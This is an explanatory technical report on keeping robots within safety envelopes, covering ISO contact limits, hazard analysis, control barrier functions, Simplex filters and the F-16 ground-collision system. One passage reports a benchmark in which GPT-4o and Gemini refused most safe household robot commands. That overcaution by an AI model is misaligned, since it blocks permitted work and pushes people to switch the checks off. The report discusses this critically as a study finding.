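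Some jobs, such as assembling a part together, bring a worker and a robot arm too close to keep a separation distance between them. *Power and force limiting* allows contact between robot and person, but keeps the force and pressure of that contact below set limits.

The speed limit comes from an energy balance, which Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, give in its final form. The method treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. Compressing a spring until it pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. The energy available in the collision is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed and μ combines the effective masses of the robot, m_r, and of the body part, m_h, so that 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h. An effective mass is how heavy something behaves at the point of contact, which for a robot depends on its posture.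 If all the collision energy goes into the spring, the force stays below the permitted maximum F_max as long as the speed is no higher than

v_max = (F_max/√k) · √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

Suppose the permitted force is 150 N, the stiffness is 25,000 N/m, the robot's effective mass is 10 kg and the body part's is 40 kg. These are round numbers chosen for the arithmetic, not limits from the standard. The spring can absorb 0.45 J, and the arm may move at about 0.34 m/s. A heavier robot has to move more slowly, so with an effective mass of 40 kg, the limit falls to 0.21 m/s.

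This calculation applies to *transient contact*, the standard's term for contact in which the body part can move away after the impact. In *quasi-static contact*, the robot traps a hand or an arm against something solid. The motors may then keep pushing after the initial energy has dissipated, so a speed limit alone is not enough. The robot must also detect the contact and stop pushing.

The shape of the tool matters as much as the speed. A 150 N force spread over 10 cm² of padded arm is a firm push, but the same force on 1 cm² of metal edge produces ten times the pressure. The standard therefore has separate limits for force and pressure. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight robot arm with tools such as screwdrivers and knives on lamb tissue and artificial skin, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. With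 collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deep into the soft tissue. An arm that is safe with a rubber gripper can be dangerous with a screwdriver, so ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in Part 1. Only an application can be collaborative, because its safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm.

Separation monitoring and force limiting can also work together. Bricher and Müller's system lets the arm run fast while people are far away. When people come near, it slows the arm to a speed safe for contact instead of stopping it. In a screwdriving task, this shortened the cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system, and they tested the system with few people and few repetitions.

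### Where the contact limits come from

The standard's force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, carried over from ISO/TS 15066, are based on pain rather than injury. According to *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, the pressure in a collision may not exceed the person's pressure pain threshold, the pressure at which they begin to feel pain. Researchers can measure this threshold on volunteers without harming them. To study injury, which they can't safely do on volunteers, they have used substitutes such as pig skin, as *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes.

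Most people feel pain well before they are injured, so a pain limit seems cautious. But pain varies greatly with the part of the body, the size of the contact surface, and whether the contact is a brief knock or steady pressure. The paper on contact size also cites a finding that obese people have significantly lower thresholds. A single limit for each body region will therefore be too high for some workers and needlessly low for others.

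Researchers also have to choose which pain threshold to measure. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* treats the first sensation of pain and the most pain a person will tolerate as separate thresholds. The choice directly affects production because the permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force. If the tolerance threshold were 50% higher than the onset threshold, a limit based on it would let the robot move 50% faster. Pain onset seems the better basis for a workplace, where people may be bumped many times a day and, unlike research subjects, haven't volunteered for it.

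Hartmann and colleagues report that the table of limits is informative, meaning it offers guidance and is not a requirement, which reflects some of this uncertainty. However, integrators must measure the forces and pressures and carry out a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head. To take the measurements, an integrator picks the worst contact points in the cell, has the robot strike an instrument there that imitates the body's stiffness, and compares the readings with the limits. The work is slow and depends on the integrator's judgement in choosing the points. Hartmann and colleagues expect it to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, and think separation monitoring or ordinary fencing will often remain the better choice where speed matters.

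Both methods are designed for working adults. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products, medical robots, places open to the public, and the hazards of an arm that travels on a mobile platform from Part 2. Designers can't simply apply these numbers to a household robot, because it may encounter children, and the standard doesn't cover their pain thresholds or how they move.

### How reliable the safety functions must be

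Even a correct formula can't protect people if the sensor or the brake fails. Engineers rate the reliability of a safety function by its *performance level* (PL), from "a", the lowest, to "e". The function must have fewer than ten dangerous failures per million hours of operation at PL b, fewer than three at PL c, and fewer than one at PL d. The *safety integrity level* (SIL) is a similar scale.

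The 2025 edition sets different requirements for two classes of robot. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. Its safety functions generally need only PL b, because the robot can do little damage if they fail. Every other industrial robot is Class II, and its safety functions generally need PL d.

IBF Solutions' extract from Part 2 lists a default performance level of PL c for the emergency stop, which a person presses, and PL d for the protective stop, which sensors trigger automatically. So by default, the standard requires the automatic stop to be more reliable than the button. This fits the EU legal rule that an emergency stop is a backup, and differs from the 1980s experiments, in which the button was the main protection.

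These levels are defaults that a designer can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment. Sources disagree on whether the list is binding. The IBF article calls the annex that contains it informative, while Hartmann and colleagues call it normative, meaning binding.

Even PL d permits some failures. One option in the draft that KEBA describes allows up to 4.43 dangerous failures in ten million hours. At that rate, a single robot running day and night would have one failure in about 258 years, and a company with 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year could expect nearly three a year. A dangerous failure means the protection would not work if somebody needed it, so most would injure nobody, provided the company found them in time.

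Research systems usually fall far short of this kind of evidence. Parma and colleagues ran their controller in Python on a desktop computer. In 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second, it failed to find a new command within its 2 ms limit and repeated the previous one. One repeated command is very unlikely to hurt anyone, but a certified version would need proof that these misses never come in long runs and that the camera reliably detects the person.

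The standard also requires the software to generate a checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings. Altering a speed limit changes the code, so an inspector can use it to confirm that the robot is running the limits people approved, though not that those limits were right.

### The cost of caution

Designing a robot on the assumption that a nearby person will never react makes it slow. Parma and colleagues compared three controllers using the same recordings of a moving person, and the table adds the controllers' lap times and path errors to the earlier results. The two newer controllers enforce the separation distance with a control barrier function, a condition that every command must satisfy.

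| Controller | Laps in 15,000 s | Time per lap | Waypoints reached | Mean path error, simulated | Mean path error, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limiter | 41 | 366 s | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Free to move around the person | 994 | 15 s | 62.9% | 3.84 cm | 2.32 cm |
| Slows down and deviates a little | 789 | 19 s | 92.9% | 1.43 cm | 1.13 cm |

The speed limiter has no reported path error because it can't leave its path. On the real arm, the third controller's average error was about half the second's. It's unclear how consistent the third controller was, because the paper's text gives a standard deviation of 0.81 cm and its chart gives 3.41 cm.

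The drop from 789 laps to 41 probably overstates how much caution reduces output. The limiter averaged 15% of the planned pace, and the third controller averaged 81%. If pace were the only difference, the limiter would have finished about 146 laps. Parma and colleagues don't explain why it finished only 41.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The conventional limiter assumes that the person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s, even when they are standing still or walking away. The newer controllers use the person's measured speed and acceleration, and can steer the robot around the person. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from better information about the person and how much comes from steering. A fairer test would give the conventional limiter the measured speed as well.

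Other studies have found smaller gains. Tonola's team, which includes three researchers from the UR10e study, replanned the arm's path as people moved and reports improvements of up to 60% over standard approaches. The size of the gain must depend heavily on how often somebody is near the robot. In a cell that people enter twice a shift, a conventional limiter would barely slow production.

The faster controllers also leave less margin for error. Measured speeds can be wrong, and people can change direction faster than a prediction allows. That is how the real UR10e ended up moving toward a person who was already too close. Assuming a speed of 1.6 m/s wastes time when people are standing still, but it also allows for someone suddenly starting to walk.

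### What injury records show

No sound data show whether robots that share space with people injure them more or less often than fenced robots do.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of injury claims, with 1,076. Of these, 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work, and the yearly number fell by 51% over the period. Reviewers classed 75.7% of the claims as involving collaborative applications, but this is weak evidence that unfenced robots are dangerous. The reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences, and they counted tasks such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative. The claims also go back to 2001, long before ISO/TS 15066 existed. Many of these robots were probably ordinary industrial arms that someone had approached to load a part or clear a jam.

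*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, over 95% of them in manufacturing. Both studies cover industrial robots in general, so they don't show how well separation monitoring or force limiting works.

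All three studies count injuries without counting how many robots were running or for how long. Helander and colleagues cite an older Swedish study that did compare accidents with operating time. It found 15 accidents among 270 robots over two and a half years, or one for every 45 years of robot operation. A common cause was somebody pressing the wrong control. A modern version of that study would have to record operating hours separately for fenced and unfenced robots, along with which protection was active when each injury occurred.

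## How is an envelope specified?

The factory standard provides formulas for keeping a robot arm away from people and for limiting how hard it hits them. Few other robots have ready-made formulas like these, so engineers have to derive the limits. They usually start with an injury to prevent and work back to quantities that sensors can measure, such as distance and speed. They then choose a threshold for each quantity, add margins for delay and sensing error, and record the assumptions behind the numbers.

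### From an injury to a number

A delivery robot's motor controller can't carry out a rule like "yield to pedestrians". *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) translates the rule in two steps. First, the route planner turns it into geometric limits: the robot must stay at least 0.5 m to the side of a pedestrian, and must stop before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is within 2 s of reaching it. The controller then turns the planned path into steering and braking that the motors and tyres can deliver. A state is safe only if it satisfies the rule, the geometric limits and the physical limits.

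Odinokov and Yavorskiy don't explain why they chose 0.5 m and 2 s, and choosing these values is the hard part. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s is 3 m from the crosswalk two seconds before reaching it. A child running at 4 m/s is 8 m away, so the robot would have to notice the child from much farther off. They were still building a first implementation when they published, so the paper has no results on whether such limits prevent collisions.

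*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to give a fuller derivation for a wheeled Amazon warehouse robot that carries stock among people at up to 2 m/s. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), older methods mainly looked for broken components, whereas STPA also looks for accidents in which every component works correctly.

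Negri starts with a loss, in this case that the robot injures or kills a worker. Negri then lists the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that could lead to the loss, such as moving fast near a person. Each hazard gives a constraint. The robot must stay farther from people than its braking distance, and it may not exceed 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person or 0.5 m/s within 1 m. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to learned policies, this first stage does not change.

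STPA then looks for commands that could break the constraints. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, list four kinds: commands that the controller omits, gives when they are unsafe, gives at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies for the wrong length of time. In one of Negri's examples, the robot sets off again while a person is still 0.8 m away. In another, the stop command comes too late because the perception software takes 150 ms.

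Negri answers the second with a requirement that engineers can test. When the robot detects a person inside its braking distance, it must issue a stop command within 100 ms in 95% of cases and within 150 ms in all cases. The 150 ms maximum equals the delay in the example of a late stop, so the requirement and the example don't fit together well. The design is still in development, and Amazon had not yet scheduled its 30-day pilot with ten robots.

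### Breaking no limit is not the same as being safe

Suppose a robot's only limit is that it must not touch a wall. It drives straight at the wall at 2 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s², so its braking distance, v²/(2a) as for the factory arm, is 1 m. If it is still moving at 2 m/s half a metre from the wall, it has not yet broken the limit, but even at full braking it will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

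The *constraint set* contains all states that break no stated limit at this moment. A state here is a pair of numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v, and the robot at half a metre is still in the constraint set. The *safe set* contains the states from which an available controller can keep the robot within its limits from now on. For this robot, those are the states where

d ≥ v²/(2a)

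At half a metre, the robot would have to move at 1.4 m/s or slower to be in the safe set. At 2 m/s, it left the safe set when it came closer than 1 m.

A set is *forward invariant* under a controller if a robot that starts inside it never leaves. The safe set above is forward invariant when the controller brakes fully. During braking, the distance to the wall shrinks at v metres per second. The distance the robot still needs for stopping shrinks at the same rate, because the speed falls at the rate a. The difference between the two therefore stays constant, and if it was not negative when braking began, the robot stops in time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) makes forward invariance the central idea of safety in control. A robot that starts in a forward invariant set stays safe for good, provided the whole set lies within the limits.

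The size of a safe set depends on the controller. A controller that brakes gently, at 1 m/s², needs 2 m to stop from the same speed. The *viability kernel* is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the robot's motors and brakes. In the wall example, full braking achieves it. For complicated machines, the kernel is often hard to compute exactly, especially if it has to allow for disturbances such as gusts of wind. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) therefore recommends finding a smaller set with a known controller that keeps the machine inside it. The smaller set leaves out some safe states, but it contains no unsafe ones as long as the model of the machine is right.

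Published limits usually describe the constraint set, as Negri's speed limits do. The warehouse robot must slow from 2 m/s to 1 m/s before it comes within 2 m of a person, so braking only at 2 m would always break the limit. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s² (Negri gives no figure), slowing takes 0.75 m, and it must start 2.75 m from a person who is standing still. If the person is walking toward it at 1.6 m/s and the brakes engage 0.15 s late, the robot must signal its brakes at about 4.1 m.

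If someone steps out from behind a shelf 0.9 m ahead, a robot moving at 2 m/s breaks the limit immediately, and no controller can prevent it. The specification has to cover this case separately, either by requiring the robot to slow down near blind corners or by assuming that nobody will appear there, which is only as reliable as the barrier that keeps people out.

### Margins and the assumptions behind them

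The 1 m stopping distance is correct only for a robot that knows exactly where it is and starts braking instantly. Negri's requirements allow up to 0.15 s before the stop command and a position error that stays below 0.2 m in 99% of cases. The table applies both figures to the robot approaching the wall.

| Speed | Braking | Delay | Position error | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.08 m | 0.20 m | 0.34 m |
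| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 1.50 m |

The distance a robot must keep from a wall is mostly allowance for error at low speed and mostly braking distance at 2 m/s, where overestimating the brakes is the most harmful mistake. If the obstacle is a person, the distance must also cover how far they walk before the robot stops, as in the factory formula.

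Each margin depends on assumptions about the site. Negri assumes an indoor warehouse, lighting between 1,000 and 10,000 lux, and at most 40 robots in a zone. The analysis describes several ways the system can become dangerous without any part breaking. In one, new lighting of a different colour cuts the perception software's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. The lighting assumption covers only brightness, so checking the stated conditions would not reveal the problem. In another, 15 people and 8 robots in view slow the system's response to 116 ms, although every component meets its specification. Eight robots is far below the limit of 40, which suggests that the number of robots is the wrong quantity to limit.

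Real sites also drift from the assumptions made about them. *Defining operating scenarios*, by Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, reports that assumptions about the workplace in a robot demonstration project held only partially. It recommends monitoring the site and changing the assumptions when necessary. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) proposes something similar for automated valet parking. Engineers first derive the permitted operating conditions from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object. Software then searches simulated runs for cases where the car met those conditions but was still unsafe, and redraws the boundaries. A person should approve the new boundaries before they take effect, because otherwise the robot would be acting within an envelope that nobody had authorised in advance.

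### Limits on actions, states, sequences and conditions

The simplest limit applies to a single action. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes flight tests in which software capped the load that an F-16's pilot could command at 4 g. Even when the pilot pulled much harder on the stick, the software passed on only 4 g. The measured load still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond, so a cap on commands also needs a margin. Such a cap is also the same wherever the machine is, even though a gentle push forward is harmless in the middle of a room but not at the top of a staircase.

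State limits restrict quantities such as position, speed and altitude. The same tests set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Capping commands would not enforce these limits, because an aircraft in a steep dive has to start pulling up well above the floor.

State limits can also restrict combinations of quantities that are harmless separately. In *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) give the rule that a mobile robot's arm must be folded whenever its base moves faster than a set speed, because an extended arm on a fast-moving base could knock someone over. Their hazard analysis of one such robot listed potentially harmful deviations over 100 lines. They wrote 13 rules from these, since one rule can cover many of the ways an accident might begin.

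Other limits concern the order of events, such as checking that a pan's lid is on before lifting the pan. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a contract with three parts. *Invariants* must hold throughout, *guards* must hold before a particular action, and *abort conditions* stop the robot immediately. Software can check such rules exactly, but Gao and colleagues point out that the check is useless if the vision system misclassifies an open pan as closed.

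The robot can't control operating conditions such as the lighting or the number of people in the room, so it can only respond when one goes outside its limits. Negri's robot must slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 s of detecting unfamiliar sensor data or a failing sensor. At 2 m/s, it could cover almost 4 m in that time, so this response needs a separate margin.

Researchers often train robots under a limit on the expected harm from unsafe events over an episode. An average like this is a poor limit for serious harm because, as Gao and colleagues note, it guarantees nothing about any individual run. A robot that injures somebody in one run out of a thousand may still be well within the limit.

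### What an approval should record

No single source lists everything that an approval needs. The table is a synthesis of the sources, with invented entries for a warehouse robot.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted task | Carry stock between storage and the picking stations |
| Place and period | Zone 3, from 1 January to 30 June |
| Numerical limits | At most 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m |
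| Assumptions | Brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² at full load; stop command within 0.15 s; no more than 15 people and 5 robots in view |
| Fallback | Slow to 0.5 m/s, then stop and call the supervisor |
| Who may change or withdraw it | The named site owner may change it; any shift supervisor may suspend it |
| What ends it | The end date, a new policy, a heavier load, or an assumption that no longer holds |

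The task and place follow the EU machinery rules. The limits and most of the assumptions follow Negri. Odinokov and Yavorskiy also call for a verified controller to take over as a fallback when the safety margin becomes too small. The named owner comes from Ghanem's rules for security software. Obi and colleagues' monitor is a model for the last entry, since it halts the robot after any violation and then rejects every further action.

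None of these sources requires an envelope to have an end date. Negri's lighting example is a good argument for one, because accuracy fell slowly over three months and no alarm went off. An end date makes somebody review the envelope again even when nothing appears to have changed.

### Limits that miss a hazard

Traditional hazard analysis works through a finite list of the machine's functions, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *ARGOS*, but a robot that takes open-ended spoken instructions has no such list. Listing situations instead quickly becomes unmanageable, since a street crossing with ten features that each have four variants gives over a million combinations. Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios*, acknowledge this rapid growth as a weakness of the kind of analysis that the urban envelope relies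 on.

To measure how much such gaps can matter, Obi and colleagues gave 100 unsafe commands to SELP and RoboGuard, two existing systems that check a robot's plans against rules. SELP authorised 26 of the commands and RoboGuard authorised 39. An example of a difficult type of command is "bring a bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom". It breaks no rule, but nobody has told the robot what is in the bottle or who the person is.

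Their own system, SafeGate, authorised none of the 100. It uses a language model to look for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person, then matches each hazard to a library of written safeguards. If the library has no entry for a hazard, SafeGate stops and prompts the user to add one. This sensibly alerts a person to the missing rule before the robot acts, but it works only if the language model detects the hazard. The researchers built the benchmark and wrote the first version of the library, so SafeGate may do worse on other people's commands. Even on similar commands, zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

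### Limits that people switch off

It's easy to prevent every accident with limits so strict that the robot can't work. In the same benchmark, two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also authorised no unsafe commands, but GPT-4o authorised only 43 of the 83 safe commands and Gemini only 10. If a robot questioned most ordinary requests, its household would probably soon look for a way around the check. Both models are old, and newer ones may judge better.

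Factory workers have long tampered with protective devices. DGUV, the German federation of accident insurers, describes a report in which about 1,000 safety experts judged that the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had been tampered with, permanently or temporarily. The reasons included making work simpler or faster. The report is old and relies on expert judgement, but the motive is easy to believe. Fogliazza and colleagues expect the same around robots when workers often need to enter a space that conventional safeguards close off. They suggest estimating how often people will need access before choosing the protection.

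Hobbs and colleagues report that the first requirement for the F-16's automatic ground-collision system was to do no harm, the second was not to interfere with the pilot, and the third was to prevent collisions. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out when an intervention would feel justified, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers then counted an automatic recovery as a nuisance unless it began with less than 1.5 s to spare. Pilots can choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or switch the system off.

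An off switch for a limit is easier to justify in a fighter jet, where the pilot's own life is at stake, than in a warehouse, where the person who overrides the limit may endanger someone else. In a warehouse, it makes more sense for the site owner to control the override and to treat frequent requests for it as evidence that the limit is badly set.

Designers can catch safety rules that would stop a robot from doing its work before anyone uses it. LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* describes a tool, based on the SMOF method, that accepts a set of safety rules only if the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work. For example, a mobile robot must always be able to get moving again, which rules out a monitor that keeps the brakes on. This test is easy to pass, though, and even the conventional speed limiter on the UR10e would pass it, despite making the robot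 slow.

A limit that is too tight can sometimes be loosened without reducing safety. In the wall example, the robot needs 1.5 m at 2 m/s. With brakes that deliver 3 m/s², a position error of 0.05 m and the same allowance for delay, it would need only about 1.02 m.

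## How does software keep a robot inside the envelope?

A program between the policy and the motors checks every command before the robot carries it out. If a command would take the robot out of its safe set, the states from which it can still stay within its limits, the program changes or replaces the command. It can switch to a simpler controller, adjust the command, or simulate an escape before accepting the command. Each method needs a safe state for the robot to end in, which is easy to find for a wheeled robot and much harder for one that has to balance.

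### A check on every command

Engineers call this design *runtime assurance*: a monitor checks an untrusted controller during operation and changes or replaces its commands when needed. The *safety filter* is the component that takes each proposed action and passes, alters or replaces it. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a mapping from the robot's state x and the desired action u_des to the action the robot actually performs, u_act:

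(x, u_des) → u_act

The filter keeps u_act as close to u_des as it can while keeping the robot within its limits.

The state of the robot driving at a wall is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The action u is its acceleration toward the wall, so +1 m/s² speeds it up and −2 m/s² is full braking. When the robot is 10 metres away and moving at 2 m/s, the filter passes almost any action from the policy. When it is 1 metre away at the same speed, the filter outputs −2 m/s² regardless of the policy's output.

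The mapping doesn't depend on how the policy arrived at its proposal, so the same filter can supervise a neural network or a person. It does depend on the state being right. If the sensors put the wall at 2 m when it is at 1 m, the filter will pass a command that causes a crash. The filter also has to be the only route to the motors, because a command that bypasses it isn't checked.

### Switching to a simpler controller

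The simplest filter either passes the policy's command or hands control to a *backup controller*, a simpler, trusted controller that brings the robot to a safe condition. This design, called Simplex, dates to work by the computer scientist Lui Sha and others in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted industrial software that could change and still be dependable (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). Seto, Krogh, Sha and colleagues used Simplex to introduce new control software while a machine was running, and demonstrated it on equipment that deposits thin films during chip manufacturing (*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, 1998).

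Sha returned to the idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the approach as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. A learned policy fits the high-performance role well because it is good at the job but nobody fully trusts it.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the monitor checks the wall robot every 0.1 s and knows nothing about what the policy will do between checks. It has to assume the worst, which here is that the robot accelerates toward the wall at 2 m/s² for the whole interval. Starting at 2 m/s, the robot would cover

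2 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.21 m

and reach 2.2 m/s. Braking from 2.2 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 2.2²/4 = 1.21 m. The monitor must therefore switch at 1.42 m, although the robot could stop within 1 m if it braked immediately. With the 0.15 s delay and 0.2 m position error from the warehouse example, the figure rises to about 1.95 m, even if the robot doesn't accelerate further during the delay.

The monitor can wait longer if it takes the proposed command into account. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, the filter calculates the state the robot would reach by the next check and accepts the command only if that state is in the safe set. If the policy proposes to hold 2 m/s, the robot would be 0.2 m closer at the next check and would then need 1 m to stop. Ignoring delay and sensing error, the filter can therefore accept the command at distances down to 1.2 m.

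Designers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. An *unlatched* filter returns it as soon as the robot is safe again, which can make the robot jerk. Suppose the worst-case monitor brakes at 1.40 m. A tenth of a second later, the robot is 1.21 m from the wall and moving at 1.8 m/s, and in the worst case it needs 1.19 m to stop. The monitor returns control to the policy, the policy speeds up, and the brakes come on again at the next check. This wears out motors and is unpleasant for anyone riding on the robot. A *latched* filter keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as the robot coming to a stop or a person looking at the problem and releasing the robot.

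For robots near people, latching seems the better default after a serious intervention. It reduces output somewhat, but it means someone learns of the failure, such as the policy steering the robot toward a wall.

### Adjusting the command

A filter can also slow the robot gradually instead of waiting and then braking hard. Many do this with a *control barrier function*, a function of the robot's state, positive inside a safe set, used to compute which actions keep the robot there. For the wall robot, a suitable function is

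h = d − v²/(2a)

where a is the braking limit of 2 m/s². This is the distance that would be left over if the robot braked fully now. At 2 m/s and 3 m from the wall, h is 2 m.

The filter limits how fast h may shrink. In each instant, the rate of change of h must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With plenty of distance to spare, the robot may use it up quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of loss also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

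To turn this into a limit on acceleration, we need to know how u affects h. The distance d changes at a rate of −v, because the robot is approaching the wall. The speed changes at a rate of u, so the braking distance v²/(2a) changes at a rate of vu/a. Subtracting one from the other gives

dh/dt = −v − vu/a

Putting this into the condition and solving for u, for a robot that is moving toward the wall, gives

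u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table shows the limit for a robot moving at 2 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Highest permitted u, α = 1 | Highest permitted u, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 m/s² | +6 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

With α = 1, the robot may not speed up once it is within 3 m. At 2 m, if the policy's command is to hold speed, the filter changes the commanded acceleration from 0 to −1 m/s². If the policy is already braking at 1.5 m/s², the filter does not change the command. With α = 4, the filter intervenes later and brakes much more sharply.

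If the policy keeps commanding 2 m/s from 3 m onward, then with α = 1 the braking builds smoothly and peaks at about 1 m/s², half the brakes' maximum. After 1.8 s the robot is 0.42 m from the wall and still moving toward it at 0.6 m/s. A Simplex monitor that switches at 1.42 m has the robot stopped at almost the same place by then, but brakes twice as hard.

The gentler approach also tolerates weak brakes better. If a heavy load halved the braking to 1 m/s², the filtered robot would hardly be affected, while the robot under the Simplex monitor would hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s. A designer could fix that by giving the Simplex monitor a larger margin, but then it too would intervene earlier.

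The condition works only if some available command always satisfies it. Here full braking does, as long as h is not negative. The function h has to include the robot's ability to stop, even though the stated limit is only that the robot must not touch the wall. If h were just d, dh/dt would be −v, which doesn't contain u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

When there is only one motor command, the filter takes the smaller of the proposed command and the limit. An arm with six joints usually has many safe commands to choose from, so the software searches for the one closest to the proposal. Hobbs and colleagues write this as a quadratic program that minimises the squared difference between the executed and proposed commands, subject to one inequality for each limit. Computers solve such problems quickly, but on the UR10e the answer didn't always arrive in time.

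### Simulating the escape in advance

The wall robot's safe set can be written in one line of algebra. For a drone or a robot with thirty joints, finding such a formula can be impractical, and the formulas engineers do find often leave out much of the true safe set.

The backup-set method avoids the formula. Engineers choose a backup controller and a small *backup set*, a group of states that are plainly safe and in which that controller can keep the robot indefinitely. For the wall robot, the controller is full braking and the backup set is standing still anywhere short of the wall. On every cycle, the filter then does the following:

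1. It predicts the state that the proposed command will lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup controller for a fixed time.
3. If the simulated robot breaks no limit on the way and finishes in the backup set, the filter passes the command.
4. Otherwise, it runs the backup controller.

When the robot is 1.3 m from the wall, the policy proposes holding 2 m/s for another 0.1 s, which would bring it to 1.1 m. The filter simulates braking from there, and the robot stops with 0.1 m to spare, so the filter accepts the command. At 1.1 m the policy proposes the same thing, which would bring the robot to 0.9 m. The simulated robot now hits the wall, so the filter rejects the command and brakes. The robot will stop in time because the filter simulated exactly this manoeuvre one cycle earlier.

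The simulation has to be long enough to reach the backup set. Stopping from 2 m/s takes one second, so a filter that simulated only half a second ahead could not confirm that the robot stops, and would hold it to 1 m/s even in an empty hall. A longer simulation takes more computing time and accumulates more model error. Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off in which engineers can either do more work beforehand to find a large backup set, which shortens the simulation, or use a small one and simulate for longer. The simulation also checks only separate instants, so the robot could in principle break a limit between two of them. Shorter time steps or an extra margin reduce that risk.

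The planner that proposes escapes does not need to be trustworthy. It can be a neural network, provided that the filter checks each escape and stores the last one that passed. If the network produces no new escape that passes, the robot follows the stored one into the backup set.

A simulated escape doesn't have to end in an abrupt switch either. Singletary and colleagues mix the two commands:

u_act = (1 − λ) u_des + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

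Here h is the smallest margin found in the simulation, and β sets how early the filter begins to act. For the wall robot, h is the same spare distance as before. With β = 1 per metre and a policy that commands constant speed, the filter brakes at about 0.3 m/s² at 3 m, 0.7 m/s² at 2 m and 2 m/s² at 1 m. If the policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the robot still speeds up slightly at 2 m, where the barrier filter with α = 1 would already be slowing it down. Computing the mixture doesn't require finding the command closest to the proposal, so it needs no optimisation and suits machines with complicated dynamics.

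| Method | Where it first intervenes at a steady 2 m/s | How hard it brakes | What engineers supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, worst case assumed | 1.42 m | 2 m/s² | A safe set and a backup controller |
| Control barrier function, α = 1 | 3 m | Up to about 1 m/s² | A function h that includes the ability to stop |
| Simulated escape with switching | 1.2 m | 2 m/s² | A backup controller, a backup set and a model to simulate |

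All three rows assume perfect sensors and brakes. The methods also overlap, since a Simplex monitor can simulate its escape maneuver, as the best-known system in service does.

### The F-16 ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulled the unconscious student out of his dive over Arizona. It has been on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. The pilot is the untrusted controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the two meet, the software takes over.

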